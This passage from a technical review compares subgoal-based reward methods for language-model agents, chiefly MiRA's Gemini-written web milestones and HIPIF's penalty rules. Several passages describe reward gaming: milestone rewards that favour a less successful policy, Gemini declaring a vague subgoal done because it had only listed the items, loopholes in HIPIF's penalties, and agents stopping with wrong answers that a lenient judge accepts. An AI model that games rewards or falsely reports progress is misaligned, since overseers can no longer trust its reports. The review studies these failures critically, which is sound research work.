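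Qian and colleagues also asked 30 non-experts to watch videos of the agents in Rescue World or Kitchen and rate how well they followed the instructions, from 1 to 5. The participants did not know which method had produced each agent. In Rescue World, agents with two-level rewards averaged 4.76 for finishing one type of supply first, compared with 2.42 for agents with flat rewards. Both types of agent received similar ratings for avoiding danger zones. In Kitchen, the averages for chopping order were 4.47 with two-level rewards and 1.70 with flat rewards.

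Some of the failed flat rewards written by the language model referred to variables that did not exist, such as the type of the last item delivered. Others used the agent's current location as a proxy for that item, which led to unintended behaviour. In iTHOR, the instruction was to avoid the stool on the way to an egg, but the flat rewards penalized being near the stool only when the agent picked up or put down an object. Agents trained with these rewards averaged −35.2 on the designers' measure of avoiding the stool, worse than the −23.4 of agents trained with no such reward.

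### Milestones for web agents

An agent that works on websites may face hundreds of different tasks, so writing subgoals for each by hand would take far more work than listing the objects in one room. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026) uses Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro to write them. Its method, MiRA, trains a smaller model to operate a web browser. To find an invoice's grand total, Gemini proposes four subgoals: go to the invoices section, search for the invoice, open its details and identify the total.

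The subgoals serve as milestones for extra reward during training. The agent has only one level and does not choose among them. Gemini also checks whether the agent has reached each subgoal, based on the instruction, the agent's past actions and the current page.

The program converts these judgements into a progress score between 0 and 1. In one of the paper's examples, the agent reaches three milestones at steps 2, 4 and 6 and stops at step 9. The score rises steadily to 0.33 at step 2 and 0.67 at step 4. It then rises to 1 at step 9 instead of step 6, so that the agent still earns something for the final steps. A network called the potential critic, $P$, learns to predict this score, and the agent's reward becomes

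$$r' = r + \alpha\,[P(s_{t+1},g) - P(s_t,g)].$$

The task reward $r$ is 1 for success, $g$ is the task, and the weight $\alpha$ is 0.3. Wang and colleagues chose this weight by trying values from 0.1 to 0.8 on separate tasks. An agent that reaches its second of four milestones earns about $0.3 \times 0.25 = 0.075$.

They tested MiRA on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on sites such as a shop, a forum and a map, using Google's open model Gemma3-12B:

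| Training of Gemma3-12B | Success rate |
|---|---|
| none for these tasks | 6.4% |
| imitation of demonstrations | 30.9% |
| imitation, then WebRL, an earlier method | 35.1% |
| imitation, then MiRA without the potential critic | about 35% |
| imitation, then MiRA | 43.0% |

Two thirds of the rise from 6.4% to 43.0% therefore came from imitating demonstrations. The milestones added about eight percentage points, or 13 of the 165 tasks. That is still a substantial improvement, and the test that measured it kept the rest of the method the same.

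Other parts of the method mattered just as much. When Wang and colleagues replaced the formula for updating the policy with a more common one, the agent's success rate reached only about 33%. MiRA combines its estimate of each step with the rewards from the rest of the episode. Without those rewards, the success rate fell to about 25% early in training and later recovered to just over 37%.

Wang and colleagues also checked how well the milestones predicted success. Of the runs that reached every milestone, 79% succeeded, and 60% of the successful runs had reached every milestone. The runs came from an agent trained with MiRA, so the milestones might predict success less well for other agents.

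A successful agent may miss a milestone because it took another route. In one published example for the shopping site, the task is to look up recent Xbox controllers, and Gemini's first subgoal is to search for them on Wikipedia. If the shop has the information, an agent could find it there and miss several milestones.

### Whether milestones bias the agent

Wang and colleagues write that their milestones guarantee better training without biasing the agent against its real goal. They also acknowledge that MiRA does not meet the conditions of potential-based shaping, so the shaping theorem cannot support this guarantee. Its formula omits the discount rate, and the potential does not return to zero when an episode ends, so an agent that fails can keep its milestone reward.

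In this made-up example, that reward changes which policy is best. Assume that the critic predicts progress perfectly and that there is no discounting:

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 25% | 20% |
| Milestones reached in a failed run | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Average task reward | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Average milestone reward | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Total | 0.38 | 0.44 |

Policy A succeeds more often, but policy B earns more reward because it gets further before failing. If the potential returned to zero at the end of every run, neither policy would keep any milestone reward, and policy A would earn more.

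Wang and colleagues argue that the agent is safe from such a bias because another network, the value critic $V$, learns only from success and failure. But MiRA updates the policy using

$$A_t = \lambda\,[r'_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)] + (1-\lambda)\,[G_t - V(s_t)],$$

where $\lambda$ is a mixing weight and $G_t$ is the discounted sum of the rewards $r'$ from step $t$ onward. The milestone reward is part of both $r'_t$ and $G_t$, so it affects the policy whatever the value critic has learned.

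Keeping the value critic separate removes a safeguard of potential-based shaping. There, the value function learns from the shaped reward, so its values offset the differences in potential when the agent compares actions. In MiRA, $V$ does not include the potential, so an action that raises predicted progress keeps its advantage in the first bracket.

The other argument is that the progress scores come only from successful runs, which ties the milestones to success. This should make harmful milestones less common, but about one in five runs that reached every milestone still failed the task.

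The possible bias is limited because, with accurate predictions and no discounting, a failed run can earn at most 0.3, while a successful one can earn up to 1.3. The rise in the success rate also suggests that the milestones helped much more than they hurt on these tasks. For future work, Wang and colleagues propose gradually withdrawing the milestone reward so that the final policy depends on the real goal. This would be sensible, and Behboudian and colleagues recommend a similar precaution for advice in general.

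The reward for success also had a problem. After training with MiRA, agents got stuck about 21% of the time, down from about 33% after imitation alone. But the rate of wrong terminations, in which the agent stops with an incorrect result, rose to about 31%. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to the model that judged success during training, which often accepted arrival at the right page without checking the answer. Wrong terminations also rose in the other trained agents, so the milestones were probably not the main cause.

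In a separate experiment without further training, Gemini 2.5 Pro used subgoals as a checklist while it worked. Its success rate rose from 23.0% to 32.1%, although it had to judge its own progress. Vague subgoals are easy to declare complete. For example, Gemini ticked off a subgoal to review a list of to-do items because it had listed the items in its own reasoning.

### Penalties for clear mistakes

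*HIPIF* (Diao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to play text games about household tasks and science experiments, without rewarding subgoals. The model proposes a subgoal, chooses actions and decides after each one whether the subgoal is complete. When it decides the subgoal is complete, the program replaces the record of those steps with a short summary, so the model has less to read.

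If the model earned a reward for every subgoal it declared complete, it could propose trivial ones or declare success too early. Diao and colleagues instead subtract 0.1 from a step's score for each of these mistakes:

- the subgoal mentions no object or place in the current environment
- in a run that eventually succeeds, a subgoal ends with an error message such as "Nothing happens"
- the same action produces the same result for the third time within a subgoal
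- the response does not follow the required format

Every step also receives 10 points if the whole run succeeds and none if it fails. The penalties for a step total at most 0.4, so every step in a successful run scores higher than every step in a failed one. In MiRA, by contrast, a failed run can earn extra reward by reaching more milestones.

The rules have loopholes. A subgoal such as putting a unicorn in the drawer would avoid the first penalty if the room has a drawer. The model could also avoid the repetition penalty by declaring a new subgoal after two identical attempts, which restarts the count. But these tricks would save the model only 0.1 points, and it could not gain more by repeating them.

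The penalties can still have a large effect on training. The program takes the step scores from eight attempts at the same task, subtracts their average and divides by their standard deviation. Suppose all eight attempts fail and one step in ten has a penalty. The average is then −0.01 and the standard deviation 0.03, so each penalized step gets a value of −3 and every other step gets about +0.33. A model that never succeeds would therefore learn to avoid these mistakes, whether or not this brought it closer to solving the task.

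Diao and colleagues removed parts of the system in turn, using a model with 3 billion parameters:

| Version | ALFWorld | VirtualHome | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 96.1% | 63.3% | 64.8% |
| Without penalties | 90.3% | 57.9% | 57.0% |
| Without the reflection step | 87.8% | 53.9% | 49.2% |
| Without subgoals and summaries | 73.9% | 46.9% | 43.1% |

In the reflection step, the model generates an explanation of whether the current subgoal is complete and what to do next. The penalties improved performance in all three games, but removing the subgoals and summaries reduced it the most. The experiment does not separate the effect of the subgoals from that of the shorter record.

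These results also don't show how much the penalties reduced reward hacking, because they measure task success rather than how often the model exploited its reward. They don't show whether penalties would work better than MiRA's milestones on the web, either. Text games respond to many mistakes with standard phrases that a simple program can recognize, whereas a website may respond to a wrong click by opening another normal page.

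Someone also has to tune the penalties. In ALFWorld, a penalty of 0.2 sped up early learning but made later training unstable, while 0.05 worked slightly less well than 0.1.

### The work that remains

The five systems leave different parts of the subgoal specification to people:

| System | Source of the subgoals | Completion check | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-SOARL | propositions chosen by the designers | a program that tests the propositions | propositions, prompts and the completion bonus |
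| SKILL-LR | a language model, with selection by return | CLIP, trained on labels from a program | the labelling program, prompts and a reliable task reward |
| L2HR | options chosen by the designers | a ready-made subtask reward | options, both basic rewards and sorted instructions |
| MiRA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | examples, demonstrations, training tasks, prompts and the milestone weight |
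| HIPIF | the agent | the agent | prompts, penalty rules and a reliable task reward |

In LLM-SOARL and L2HR, people still decide what the subgoals are. In SKILL-LR, the language model proposes them, but someone has to write a program that recognizes the key, the door and the goal to check whether each subgoal is complete. For a single small game, a designer who can write that program could also quickly list the three subgoals, so most of the designer's work is now writing the completion check.

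MiRA saves much more work. Its training pool contains 1,573 tasks selected by people, which at four subgoals each would require more than 6,000 handwritten subgoals. Wang and colleagues instead gave Gemini two examples for each type of website and refined the prompt. Gemini also judges whether a subgoal is complete, so nobody has to write thousands of tests. HIPIF's general rules likewise cover many tasks within a game.

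This saving depends on a reliable judge. A programmer can read a completion test and correct a faulty condition, as with the dropped key in DoorKey. A language model's errors are harder to find, and one poorly worded prompt can affect every task. Comparing milestones with final success is not enough to find these errors, because when an agent succeeds but appears to miss a milestone, the milestone may have been unnecessary or the judge may have failed to detect it.

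A person can distinguish these cases by checking a sample of the judgements. Wang and colleagues did this for a separate program that sorts failed runs into types, and the program agreed with human labels in 37 of 40 cases. Checking the milestone judge this way would take far less work than writing all the tests, but someone would still have to decide what counts as reaching each milestone.
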